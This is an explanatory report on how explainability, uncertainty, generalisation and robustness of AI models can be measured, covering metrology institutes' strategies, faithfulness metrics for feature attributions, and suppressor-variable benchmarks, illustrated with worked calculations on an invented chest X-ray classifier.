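# Quantitative indicators of explainability, uncertainty, generalisation and robustness in AI

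## The four qualities and what an indicator has to do

Explainability, uncertainty, generalisation and robustness are qualities of artificial intelligence (AI) systems that an accuracy figure does not measure. If a system is right nine times in ten, its users may still not know why it gave a particular answer or how far to trust it, and its accuracy may fall when it is used in another hospital or on slightly blurred pictures. The four qualities appear together in *Metrologie und KI* (2022), the AI strategy of the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB), Germany's national institute for metrology, the science of measurement. NPL, PTB's British counterpart, describes such institutes as independent, government-backed bodies that maintain a country's measurement standards. PTB put developing quantitative measures for the four qualities at the centre of its work on assessing AI.

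### Models, test data and confidence

An ordinary program for sorting a list of numbers contains the steps for sorting. Adel, Bilson and colleagues (2024) explain in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* that in machine learning, the branch of AI at issue here, a learning algorithm processes a collection of examples, called the training data, and produces a model that then does the task. A model for X-rays is typically a long calculation with many adjustable numbers. The algorithm tunes these numbers until the output matches the labels that doctors gave to the training images, so nobody writes down the rule the model follows. PTB concluded that testers can hardly check such a system from its source code alone, because the system may have picked up unwanted peculiarities of the training data.

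Testers therefore run the model on test data, which are cases they kept out of training. In the classic set-up, whose history *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) traces, the training and test data come from the same distribution, meaning the same mix of cases. A good result is then evidence that the model will do well on more cases from that mix. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (Kläs, 2018) gives the example of a traffic-sign model that developers tested on German signs and drivers then use in the United States. Shift can also happen over time within Germany, which according to Kläs introduced, changed or retired more than 40 signs in 2017 alone.

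Many models return a confidence with each answer, an estimate between 0 and 1 of the probability that the answer is right. Answers with a confidence of 0.95 are not guaranteed to be right 95 times in 100.

All the worked calculations from here on use one invented example, a model that classifies a chest X-ray as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Its figures are round so that a reader can check them on paper. The model classifies 98% of its training images and 900 of 1,000 test X-rays correctly. It attaches one of only three confidence values to each prediction (a real model would return many different ones).

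| Confidence | Test X-rays | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 500 | 480 | 96% |
| 0.95 | 300 | 270 | 90% |
| 0.85 | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The grouping matters because, as Kläs points out, nobody can judge a single uncertainty estimate on its own. If the detector returns 0.99 for one patient and is wrong, the 0.99 may still have been correct, since one such answer in a hundred should be wrong. The 500 answers tell us more as a group, because about 495 of them should be right at 0.99 and only 480 are. A cruder approach, which *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) describes as naïve, uses the overall error rate on the test data as the estimate for every case. For the detector, that would be 10% for every X-ray, clear or murky.

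### What each quality means to a user

Explainability is the extent to which people can find out why a system produced its output. A radiologist who sees the detector flag an X-ray wants to know what in the picture led it to do so. In its glossary, PTB asks explainable systems for "comprehensible justifications", which means that people have to be able to follow the justification and that it has to be true of the model. An explanation can meet either requirement without the other. PTB also separates explanations of an individual decision from explanations of how a whole model works.

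Uncertainty is the doubt about an output, and the radiologist wants to know how sure she can be with this patient. Metrologists regard a measurement without a stated uncertainty as incomplete. Adel and colleagues apply the same rule to medicine, arguing that a practitioner cannot make an informed decision about a test result without considering its margin of error. The stated uncertainty should be accurate, even if it is high. For example, a detector that returned 0.75 for cases it gets right three times in four would give its user the information she needs.

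Generalisation (PTB writes "generalisability") is how well a model's performance carries over to cases outside its training data. It concerns the buyer most, because the detector's scores of 98% on training images and 90% on test images were not measured on the buyer's own patients.

PTB's glossary defines robustness as a system's ability to deal with input data that are "erroneous, noisy, unknown or maliciously manipulated". An official who has to approve the detector would ask whether its verdict changes when the exposure is slightly off or someone has tampered with the file.

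The same questions arise for language models, which answer in text, and for agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Their input is a written request instead of an image. They also raise a new concern, because two runs of the same request may end differently.

### PTB's strategy and the missing metrics

For uncertainty, metrology already has a worldwide standard, the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM). PTB found many approaches in AI but no equivalent standard. It argues that without a standard measure, nobody can compare the uncertainties of two AI methods. PTB would like the standard to follow the principles of the GUM, so that an AI method and a classical method doing similar work would receive the same uncertainties. The main difficulty, according to PTB, is that the uncertainty estimate for an AI method depends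 strongly on the individual problem.

PTB divided uncertainty by source, and took the division from Kläs, a software engineer at a Fraunhofer institute:

- Limits of the model fit. The detector makes some errors even on sharp images of the kind it learned from.
- Data quality. A blurred or underexposed X-ray adds doubt to whatever doubt was there before.
- A mismatch between the contexts of training, testing and use. Kläs's term is scope compliance, the likelihood that the model is currently working on the kind of case its makers intended. A detector for adults that receives the X-rays of children is out of scope.

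The three sources of uncertainty call for different treatment. Test statistics can estimate the first. For the second, input quality, Kläs describes a conflict inside the model: an image's low resolution does not help the model recognise what the image shows, so training tends to discard that information, although a good uncertainty estimate would need it. The third, use outside the intended scope, undermines estimates of the other two, because statistical guarantees from a test set hold only within that scope. It is the same problem as distribution shift. The four qualities therefore overlap, and a failure to generalise can show up as an uncertainty estimate that is far too low.

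PTB also aimed for a standardised measure of explainability, but was less sure of reaching one. It held that researchers first have to define explainability and work out which inferences an explanation should allow, and it considered defining several classes of explainability accordingly. It conceded that the research might produce no uniform measure, only "a catalogue with concrete benchmarks for different applications" (a benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring them). This is a large concession for a metrology institute, which works with units that apply everywhere, such as the metre. A benchmark score for explanations of brain scans has no obvious meaning for explanations of loan decisions.

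According to PTB's *AI-Met* page, the institute set up a competence centre for AI and metrology in January 2025. The accepted metrics had still not arrived. EURAMET, the association of European metrology institutes, made their absence the starting point of a research topic in its 2025 funding call, EURAMET's *Metrological foundations for benchmarking the performance of Artificial Intelligence*. Work on standards for governance and risk management was moving ahead, it found, but the lack of generally accepted metrics for AI performance and data quality was holding back standards on the technical side of testing. (The EU AI Act itself, as a slide by Schaeffter (2024) recalls, gives metrology bodies a part in working out how to measure accuracy and robustness.)

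The call asked for a common framework for the uncertainty of AI outputs, with at least three use cases from medicine or other high-risk fields and from metrology, and for guidelines that could later extend the GUM. It also asked for quantitative metrics of explainability, accuracy and robustness, but not of generalisation. Even metrologists had not settled the vocabulary, since the call divides uncertainty differently from PTB. It separates a part from the model (epistemic) and a part from the data (aleatoric), but has no separate category for use outside the intended scope.

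EURAMET (2026) announced the outcome of the call in January. Its results table, *Selected Research Topics (SRTs) for Metrology Partnership Call 2025 Regulation*, lists the topic and a neighbouring one on AI benchmark data for neurodegenerative diseases as "Not Funded". Topics without applicants are marked "No bid", so at least one group of institutes seems to have applied for each of these two. The call produced no project to develop such metrics, but losing a competitive call is not evidence that they are impossible.

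### Where generalisation ends and robustness begins

PTB treated robustness and generalisability together, as a matter of how AI methods handle input that deviates from the training data. One of its examples is a method that fails because the training data lacked certain features. The other is an adversarial attack, in which someone makes a slight, deliberate change to a harmless input so that the method fails. Adel and colleagues list robustness and generalisability as separate technical characteristics. Usage in the field varies, and PTB's glossary lists "unknown" inputs under robustness, although many would put them under generalisation.

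Suppose the detector does worse on grainy X-rays from an old machine at another clinic. This could be called a failure of either generalisation or robustness, but the choice of test affects how easily a tester can identify the cause. The tester can add grain to a copy of one of the 1,000 test X-rays and compare the detector's verdicts on the original and the copy. If the verdicts differ, the grain must be the cause, provided the detector always gives the same answer for the same image. A thousand X-rays from the old machine would also show different people, who may be older or sicker, so a lower score could have several causes.

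From here on, generalisation concerns new cases and new populations, while robustness concerns changes that someone makes to a given input and repeated runs of a given task. The two overlap slightly, because researchers often add artificial noise to images to imitate those from worse machines. Experiments are needed to establish how closely the noisy images match the real ones.

### Indicator, validity, repeatability

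Nobody can observe robustness or explainability directly. Salaudeen and colleagues use the psychologists' word "construct" for such an abstract quality, and "criterion" for something a tester can observe directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular textbook. An indicator is a number that comes from a stated procedure and serves as evidence about a construct. The detector's 90% on those 1,000 X-rays is a direct observation, and it becomes an indicator of generalisation when a buyer takes it as evidence of how the detector will perform on next winter's patients.

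An indicator's worth depends on its validity and repeatability. Validity is the degree to which it measures the quality it is named after. Repeatability is the degree to which it gives the same value when the measurement is repeated with different but equally defensible settings.

This second definition is wider than the official one in metrology. In the third edition of the field's international vocabulary, published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), the *measurement repeatability* entry defines the term as precision under repeatability conditions. The *repeatability condition of measurement* entry lists these as the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and place, within a short time. This is often too easy a test for software, because a program with fixed settings usually gives the same result again. But the result can depend on the settings.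 To measure how much a region of an X-ray matters to the detector, someone can cover it with black, grey or a blur, and may get three different numbers with no good reason to prefer one. This is closer to what JCGM calls reproducibility conditions, under which operators, places and measuring systems may all differ. JCGM has since published a new edition of the vocabulary, *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026).

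An indicator can be perfectly repeatable and still invalid. Suppose a man steps on a bathroom scale five times and reads 90.0 kilograms each time. The reading is repeatable and, if the scale works properly, a valid measure of his weight. It is not a valid measure of how fat he is, because a rower and an office worker of the same height can both weigh 90 kilograms while one has half the body fat of the other. A more precise scale would not fix this, and neither would checking the reading against other scales, since they would agree only because they also measure weight.

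*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) states that agreement among indicators supports validity only together with an account of why they measure the intended property, because they may agree due to a shared bias or convention.

The man's claim changed between the two uses, but the scale did not. The central idea of Salaudeen and colleagues' framework is that validity depends on the claim a number is used to support, and that testers need more evidence the further their claim goes beyond what they measured. For example, if a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, it is a short step to infer that it can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, but a very long one to infer that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. A number that is too weak to support the second inference can still support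 the first, so the remedy for doubtful validity is often to narrow the claim rather than find a new metric.

In practice, many testers never state the claim. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, written for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards institute NIST, Keller, Steed and Bergman observe that many evaluators of AI systems do not say precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid. With AI agents, for example, *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) criticises the habit of treating different scoring methods as interchangeable measures of a single "success", when an agent may complete a task while breaking the operator's policy.

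Because the quality itself can't be observed directly, validity has to be checked indirectly. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) lists several checks that go back to Jacobs and Wallach, who brought measurement theory from the social sciences to computing. These include whether an indicator covers all relevant aspects of the quality, whether it correlates with other measures of the same quality, and whether its results agree with hypotheses that are already well supported. The scales in the neighbourhood would easily pass the second check. A harder check is to construct a case with a known right answer and see whether the indicator finds it. This approach led PTB researchers to study suppressor variables, which are features unrelated to the target that still improve a prediction by helping to remove noise from another feature.

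## Testing an explanation by removing the inputs it names

For most models in use, nobody knows the correct explanation of an answer in advance. Testers therefore often use a test that needs only the model. They remove the parts of the input identified as important in the explanation and check whether the output changes.

The check applies mainly to feature attributions, which are explanations that score each input feature, such as a pixel or a word, by its importance to a prediction. For the pneumonia detector, this would be a heat map laid over the X-ray. Gradient-based methods compute the scores from how much the output changes when each pixel is altered very slightly. Perturbation-based methods such as Occlusion cover each patch of the image in turn and record how the probability changes. Attention-based methods use the weights with which a transformer, the type of network behind most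 language models, combines the parts of its input.

These methods often disagree. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky et al., 2026) applied 13 of them to models that process scanned documents. One model sorts documents into 16 classes using both the text and the image of the page, and the methods disagreed about how much it relies on the image rather than the text. Among the most important tenth of its features, raw attention placed 83% in the page image, Occlusion 59% and Integrated Gradients (a gradient-based method) 18%.

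The test concerns faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) follows Jacovi and Goldberg in distinguishing faithfulness from plausibility. A heat map centred on the lungs looks plausible to a radiologist, but if the model relies on a hospital's stamp in the corner of the image, a faithful map marks the stamp. A faithful map may also mark a suppressor variable, which the model uses even though it has no connection with the disease. Whether faithful explanations help people is a separate question that requires experiments with people.

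### Pixel flipping, deletion and insertion

Pixel flipping is the basic removal test:

1. Rank the features by their attribution scores.
2. Replace the highest-ranked feature with a neutral value, such as black.
3. Run the model again and record the probability of its original answer.
4. Continue down the ranking until no features are left.

If the explanation is faithful, the probability should fall quickly. The usual summary is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which goes back to Samek and colleagues. Write x₀ for the original input, xₖ for the input after k removals, L for the number of removals and f for the probability of the original answer. Then

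AOPC = 1/(L+1) × Σ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)], summed from k = 0 to L,

and the tester averages the result over many inputs. A higher value is better. The deletion score is the area under the same curve, so there a lower value is better.

Insertion starts at the other end, with a blank or blurred image, and puts the features back with the most important first. The probability should rise quickly, and a larger area under the curve is better. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, write both scores as averages over a series of fractions q:

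Deletion = average of f(input without its top fraction q)

Insertion = average of f(input without its bottom fraction q)

Suppose the heat map divides an X-ray into four regions, and the detector can now return any probability, not just the three values it had before. The detector initially gives a 0.9 probability of pneumonia. The tester then blacks out the regions one by one, once in the heat map's order and once in a random order.

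| Regions removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map's order | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.375 |
| Random order | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.5625 |

The area under each curve is the average of the midpoint heights of the four straight segments that join its points. In the first row these heights are 0.7, 0.4, 0.25 and 0.15, so the area is 0.375. Both curves end at 0.1 because every region has been removed by then, so the orders differ only in how soon the probability falls. The AOPC is 0.5 for the heat map's order and 0.35 for the random one.

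The score of 0.375 means little without the random row for comparison. If any small change to the image made a model's predicted probability drop sharply, every heat map would get a low deletion score. Saifullah and colleagues therefore ranked methods by how far their AOPC exceeded that of random removal orders. Conventions for calculating the area also vary, so a plain average of the five probabilities in the first row would give 0.4 instead.

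### Faithfulness correlation and infidelity

Deletion and insertion use only the order in which the scores rank the features. If one feature scores 0.41 and the next 0.40, the result is the same as if they had scored 0.8 and 0.01. Faithfulness correlation and infidelity also use the size of the scores. For both, the tester removes random sets of features, adds up the scores of the removed features and compares this sum with the drop in the output.

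Call the four regions A, B, C and D, in the heat map's order, and let their scores be 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the drops in the first row of the table. If the random order was D, B, C, A, the second row supplies three further sets to check:

| Removed | Drop according to the scores | Actual drop | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| B and D | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B, C and D | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.04 |

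Faithfulness correlation is the correlation between the two middle columns, here 0.97. Infidelity is the average squared error, here about 0.014, and lower is better. Doubling all the scores leaves the correlation at 0.97 but raises infidelity to about 0.051. Real tests use many more sets, and the sets used for the correlation are normally all the same size.

The general definition of infidelity, from Yeh and colleagues, allows any kind of change to the input:

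Infidelity = average of [I·Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

Here I is a random change that the tester subtracts from the input x, Φ is the list of scores, and I·Φ is the change in output that the scores predict. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains that the choice of I determines what the metric tests: small random noise on every pixel tests the response to noise, while changes to a few features test the effect of removing them.

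The example also shows a limit of feature attribution. Removing D first lowers the model's output by 0.05, but removing it last lowers the output by 0.1, because the regions are partly redundant. No single score for D can be right in both cases. A list of scores can at best keep the average error small, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the list with the lowest infidelity as a least-squares fit, like a regression line. The best list depends on which changes the tester samples.

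### What to put in the hole

A tester who removes a pixel from an image has to put something in its place, because the model expects a value at every position. Covering one lung in an X-ray with a black square, for example, causes distribution shift, because the resulting image is unlike anything in the detector's training data. If the predicted probability of pneumonia then falls, the square may have hidden the evidence for pneumonia, or the detector may just be responding erratically to an unfamiliar image.

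Saifullah and colleagues tested candidate replacement values to find the least disruptive one. They replaced random portions of the input, from 10% to 80%, with each candidate and chose the one that reduced the model's performance least. This was usually the average image for images and a special mask token for text. They reasoned that every candidate removes information, so any extra damage probably comes from the altered input being unusual. Their reasoning is sensible but not conclusive, because a replacement can also do little damage by leaving some information in place, as a mild blur does.

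In ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", the tester blanks out the top-ranked pixels in all training and test images, trains a new model on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on images with blank patches, the unfamiliarity of those patches no longer explains a fall in accuracy. Retraining takes a lot of computation, so *H-Sets* (2026), on groups of pixels that matter jointly, and *Smaller is Better* (2025), on AI in vehicles, both avoid ROAR.

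A more basic problem is that the retrained model is not the one being tested. Suppose pneumonia is visible in both lungs but the detector uses only the left. A faithful heat map marks the left lung. A new model trained without the left lung would learn to use the right lung and do almost as well, so ROAR would give the correct map a poor score. ROAR measures how much information about the diagnosis the marked pixels contain, and a model may ignore much of that information.

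ROAD ("remove and debias") keeps the original model and instead improves how the removed pixels are filled in. It uses noisy linear imputation, which estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise. The tester removes more and more of the top-ranked pixels and tracks the model's accuracy on the test set. *Smaller is Better* states that this avoids distribution shift, but *H-Sets* makes the safer claim that it minimises unnatural inputs. An X-ray that is mostly smooth grey filling still doesn't look like a chest. The filling can also restore what the tester meant to remove. If the edge of a shadow on the lung remains visible, estimating the missing pixels from that edge will partly rebuild the shadow.

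*H-Sets* computed its ROAD scores with Quantus, an open-source toolkit of metrics for evaluating explanations. With a shared toolkit, researchers don't have to write their own version of each metric and risk introducing errors. They still have to choose which metric to use and what to replace the removed inputs with.

### How far the metrics agree

Saifullah and colleagues ran the largest of the comparisons discussed here. They scored the 13 attribution methods with 17 metrics, across eight datasets and four models, and checked whether the faithfulness metrics put the methods in the same order. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two metrics give the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

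| Metric | What the tester compares | Agreement with the other faithfulness metrics |
|---|---|---|
| AOPC, and two variants with other removal orders | Output as features go or return in ranked order | Strong, among themselves and with the next two rows |
| Faithfulness estimation | Scores and drops for single features | Strong |
| Faithfulness correlation | Scores and drops for random sets | Strong |
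| Sensitivity-N | As above, but with squared errors | Moderate, about 0.5 to 0.65 |
| Monotonicity correlation | Ranking of scores and of output changes for single features | Weak, and only with faithfulness estimation |
| Infidelity (noise version) | Predicted and actual effect of random noise | None |
| Monotonicity | Whether the output rises at every step of insertion | None |

Monotonicity and infidelity failed for different reasons. Monotonicity is either 1 or 0, and it was nearly always 0 because one small dip in the curve is enough to make it 0. Infidelity gave almost the same value for every method except the two based on attention. Saifullah and colleagues judged both metrics unreliable, but they tested only the random-noise version of infidelity. Sensitivity-N, which they describe as a special case of infidelity, removes features instead and gave moderately consistent rankings,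 so infidelity's poor results may be due more to the choice of noise than to the formula.

The strong agreement in the upper rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because these metrics all replace the same groups of words and image patches with the same values. Occlusion and Feature Ablation, which were among the best methods on faithfulness, also calculate their scores by replacing parts of the input with those values. Feature Ablation scores each feature by the drop its removal causes, and faithfulness estimation checks whether the scores match those drops, so the two calculations are nearly the same. Many of the differences between methods were also not statistically significant.

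Less similar metrics can contradict each other. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that three established definitions of faithfulness rank the same pair of explanations differently, and concludes that choosing one isn't a neutral measurement decision. For example, a heat map for the detector that puts the regions in the right order but doubles every score has a perfect deletion score and high infidelity. A heat map that instead swaps two regions with similar scores has a slightly worse deletion score but may have almost no infidelity.

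Even deletion and insertion can rank the same method very differently. Zhang and McMillan compared 11 established methods on two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet50, and two collections of photographs. In all four combinations, Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score and the worst insertion score. On VGG16 with ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, its deletion score was 0.039, compared with 0.075 for the next best method, and its insertion score was 0.098, compared with 0.487 for the best method. A likely reason is that Integrated Gradients often gives high scores to isolated pixels all over the image. Blacking them out leaves many small holes that disrupt the model's classification, and showing only those pixels leaves specks in which the model cannot identify anything.

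By contrast, *H-Sets* reports that with ROAD it makes no difference whether the tester removes the most or the least important pixels first. This would fit the idea that unnatural inputs cause much of the disagreement.

The evidence on the replacement value is mixed. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of methods on deletion and insertion is highly sensitive to it. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, scored three methods on one image classifier by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area, with three different fillings:

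| Method | Noise | Black | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM (their own) | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 |
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 |

The order stayed the same, but Ra-NEM's lead over RISE shrank from about 0.20 with black to 0.06 with blur. These three methods are far apart, and methods with closer scores could well change order. Researchers commonly use black for deletion and blur for insertion, so a published score usually depends on both fillings.

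### Optimising the score directly

Zhang and McMillan tested whether a high insertion score means that an explanation is faithful. If it does, the explanation with the highest possible score should be the most faithful. Their method, Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), adjusts a heat map for each image to make the insertion curve as high as possible.

EQO achieved by far the highest insertion scores. On ImageNet it reached 0.729 with VGG16 and 0.849 with ResNet50, compared with 0.487 and 0.566 for the best established methods. But its maps showed fragmented patches with no recognisable object, and on ImageNet their deletion scores were worse than those of every established method.

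Zhang and McMillan investigated by examining the models' internal channels. An image classifier of this type contains hundreds or thousands of channels, each of which responds to some visual pattern. To find the channels behind the prediction for each original image, they switched off channels one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal most reduced the probability of the model's answer, until that probability had fallen below half its starting value. They then repeated the insertion test with these channels switched off. If a heat map shows what the model used, its score should fall sharply.

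Switching off the selected channels left the established methods with between 36% and 46% of their insertion score, while EQO kept 79% on VGG16 and 82% on ResNet50. Switching off the same number of random channels made almost no difference to any method. EQO had found pixels that lead the model to the same answer by another route, which Zhang and McMillan call pathway rerouting. In a further test, they optimised patterns starting from a black image, and the models predicted the requested object at least 92.8% of the time, although the picture contained no such object.

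Zhang and McMillan avoided rerouting by blocking every optimisation step that pushed the model's internal state further from its state on the original image. The surviving share fell to 36% and 42%, while the insertion scores, 0.512 and 0.590, were still slightly above those of the established methods. The channel check has weaknesses too, since switching channels off may also put the model in an unnatural state. A transformer version, which masks image patches instead of channels, failed to distinguish EQO from two ordinary methods. Zhang and McMillan didn't test whether ROAD's filling would prevent the rerouting.

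Møller and colleagues had better results with the same idea. Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network on 10,000 images to produce rankings with good insertion and deletion curves, instead of optimising each heat map separately. During training, it switches at random between black, blurred and noisy fillings for the removed pixels. Its combined score averaged 0.494 over four classifiers, the highest of nine methods, although it came fifth on VGG16. It also did well on tests it was not trained for. For example, blacking out pixels in Ra-NEM's order changed ResNet50's predicted class after 16.8% of the image on average, compared with 24.2% for RISE and 31.3% for Integrated Gradients.

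A network that has to work for any image is probably less able to exploit a loophole in a single image. But Møller and colleagues looked only at outputs and heat maps, so nobody knows how much of Ra-NEM's score would remain under the channel check. A high insertion score shows that the marked pixels are enough to produce the answer when the other pixels are filled in a particular way, not that they produced it in the original image.

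### Attributions for language models

In a language model, the features are the tokens of the request, which are words or parts of words. Deleting words creates the same problem as blacking out pixels, because a sentence with half its words missing is unlike normal text. Zhao and Shan therefore proposed a softer test in 2024 that uses a word's attribution score as the probability of keeping it, so a word with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of staying. If the word is not kept, the tester sets its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, to zero.

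The test compares the model's probabilities for the next word before and after this change, using a measure called the Hellinger distance. Let D₀ be the distance when every word is zeroed, D the distance when words stay with the probabilities given by their scores, and D′ the distance when words go with those probabilities. Then

Soft sufficiency = (D₀ − D) / D₀, or 0 if this is negative

Soft comprehensiveness = D′ / D₀

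Sufficiency is the counterpart of insertion and comprehensiveness the counterpart of deletion. Higher is better for both.

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found that this design is flawed because a method that gives high scores to everything keeps more words and therefore looks more sufficient. On film reviews, with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average, while the common gradient-based methods kept about 20. The random scores had a soft sufficiency of 0.132, compared with 0.089 for the best of six established methods.

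Huang and Chan's correction makes all methods keep the same share of words, π, on average. It raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the scores average π. For example, two words with scores of 0.64 and 0.16 average 0.4. To raise the average to 0.6, the tester sets α to 0.5, which takes the square root of each score and gives 0.8 and 0.4. The order of the words stays the same. They repeat this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

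With the correction, random scores fell to last place on average sufficiency for both models tested, but on average comprehensiveness they still beat several established methods. For one model, on a set of short film-review sentences, they beat all eight attribution methods on comprehensiveness, including one that Huang and Chan had developed. Setting embeddings to zero is also still an unnatural change, as Huang and Chan acknowledge.

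When the methods did beat random scores, π was usually above 0.5, so the sufficiency test kept more than half the words. Huang and Chan give two possible explanations. The models may need most of the surrounding text to do the task, or the attribution methods may rank the most important words in the wrong order.

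## Testing an explanation against a known right answer

Huang and Chan could not choose between their two explanations because nobody knew which words the models needed. Testers can avoid this problem by making the data themselves. For example, they could paste an artificial shadow into half of a set of normal chest X-rays and train a model to pick out the altered images. Only the pixels under the shadow distinguish the two groups, so a correct heat map should mark only those pixels.

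The same idea works for other kinds of data. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses tables with 20 columns, of which five determine the label and 15 contain only noise. In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026), Haufe, Wilming and colleagues also point to brain scans with artificial lesions and a set of texts for gender classification. Most of this group works at PTB or the Technische Universität Berlin.

### Scoring the overlap

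Localisation scores measure how well a heat map matches the right region. Suppose a tester divides an X-ray into 16 squares and the shadow covers four of them. The heat map gives these four squares scores of 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0. It gives two of the other squares 0.25 and 0.15, and the remaining ten 0.

- The pointing game checks only whether the highest-scoring square lies in the right region. Here it does, so the map scores a hit.
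- Precision takes as many top squares as the right region contains. Two of the top four lie under the shadow, so precision is 0.5.
- Relevance mass accuracy is the share of all the importance that falls in the right region, here 0.6.

The scores differ most when a model uses only part of the evidence. If the model recognises the shadow from a single square, a faithful map marks only that square. Its relevance mass accuracy is 1, but its precision could be as low as 0.25, because squares with a score of zero fill the other three places in the top four.

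*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) therefore relies mainly on the mass score, there called importance mass accuracy, and on the earth mover's distance. The earth mover's distance treats the heat map as a pile of earth and calculates the work needed to move it into the right region, so a near miss is penalised less than a distant one.

In Clark and colleagues' benchmark, models classify small grey images containing a T, an L or both, each made of four blocks, on a noisy background. In the easiest task, one class has a T at the top left and the other has an L at the bottom right. In a harder task, the position and rotation of the shapes vary. In another, every image contains both shapes. One class has both brighter or both darker than the background, and the other has one brighter and one darker. Clark and colleagues tested 16 explanation methods on models with at least 80% accuracy.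 As controls, they used random numbers, the image itself and two edge-detection filters, none of which depend on the model.

No method was best in every test. With smooth background noise, a simple edge filter beat nearly all of them on the moving shapes and on the images with both shapes. Clark and colleagues concede that the moving shapes stood out unusually strongly, which probably favoured the edge filter. They also found that two models with similar accuracy could have explanations of very different quality.

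Smooth noise lowered the scores in most tasks. In such noise, neighbouring pixels have similar values, so a model can use a pixel just outside the T to subtract the noise from pixels inside it. The outside pixel is a suppressor variable, meaning that it helps the model predict the class even though it has nothing to do with the class itself.

### Suppressor variables and the statistical association property

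Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a model can diagnose the disease better if it adjusts each reading for the patient's age. An explanation that marks age as important could lead a doctor to believe that older people get the disease more often.

They propose the statistical association property (SAP) to rule this out. An attribution method has the property if a non-zero score for a single feature (a statistically significant one, where chance plays a part) always means that the feature is statistically associated with the target:

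score of xⱼ ≠ 0 ⇒ xⱼ and y are not independent

The SAP does not require a method to include every feature associated with the target, and it does not determine how large any score should be. Haufe and colleagues regard it as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a useful attribution.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what common methods do in a case with only two features:

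x₁ = z + n₁

x₂ = n₂

Here z is the class, either +1 or −1 with equal probability, and n₁ and n₂ are noise. In one of Wilming and colleagues' settings, the noise has variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8. Since x₂ is only noise, a model given only x₂ can do no better than guess. But n₂ helps to estimate n₁. The best estimate is 0.8 × √(0.8/0.5) × n₂, or about 1.012 × n₂, so the best linear model calculates x₁ − 1.012x₂. Scaled as they do, so that their squares add up to 1, the weights become 0.703 and −0.711.

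The feature with no connection to the class therefore has a slightly larger weight than the informative one. This is justified because using both features instead of x₁ alone raises the best model's accuracy from about 87% to about 97%.

The table gives the scores of several methods for this model.

| Method | What the score measures | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in output for a tiny change in the feature | 0.70 | −0.71 |
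| Pixel flipping | Rise in squared error when the feature is removed | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Permutation importance | Rise in squared error when the feature's values are shuffled between cases | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| SHAP (marginal version) | Average contribution to the output over all orders of adding features | 0.70 × x₁ | −0.71 × x₂ |
| Pattern | Covariance of the feature with the model's output | Positive | 0 |

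Only Pattern gives x₂ a score of zero. The model removes exactly the noise that x₂ measures, so its output does not covary with x₂. The covariance of x₁ and x₂ is 0.506 and the variance of x₂ is 0.5, which makes the covariance of x₂ with the output 0.703 × 0.506 − 0.711 × 0.5 = 0.

Haufe and colleagues' list of methods that give importance to suppressors also includes LIME (which fits a simple model around one case), Integrated Gradients, partial dependence plots, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and counterfactual explanations (which look for the smallest change to the input that would alter the decision). The methods that pass this test, such as Pattern, all use the statistics of the training data as well as the model.

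Researchers mostly use pixel flipping to evaluate explanations. It is on the list because Wilming and colleagues treat it as an explanation method, since it too produces a number for each feature. If removing a suppressor makes the model perform worse, a removal test will give a better score to any heat map that marks the suppressor, so the test cannot show that a method lacks the SAP.

Finding methods that reject suppressors in realistic models is harder. PatternNet, an earlier extension of Pattern to neural networks, did well on the linear task in *XAI-TRIS* but poorly on most of the others. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) presents a newer extension, PatternLocal. Haufe and colleagues report that it improves on existing methods in benchmarks and has the SAP under well-defined conditions.

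### True to the model or true to the data

The best model does use x₂, so one could object that an explanation of the model should reflect this. On this view, the 0.25 from pixel flipping correctly measures how much the model depends on x₂.

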